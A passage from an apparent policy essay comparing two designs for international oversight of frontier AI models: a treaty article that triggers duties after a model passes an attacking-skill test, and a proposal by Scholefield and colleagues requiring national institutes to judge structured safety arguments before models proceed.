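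This would handle the open-weight case better, because an institute could intervene before there were finished weights to publish. It would also cover accidents during training and testing, which the five articles do not. It would do little more about the intelligence operation, since each government would still have to pause its own project.

The two designs also place the burden of proof differently. Under Article 2, no special duties apply to a model until it passes a test of attacking skill. Scholefield and colleagues want the institutes to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk. Their approach is safer when tests miss something, but they acknowledge that current tests cannot certify a model as safe. They suggest that developers could combine several kinds of evidence into a structured argument for an institute to judge. An American and a Chinese institute could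 read the same argument and reach opposite conclusions about what is acceptable. Article 2's standard of one success in ten is much cruder, but either institute could rerun the test to check the other's result.
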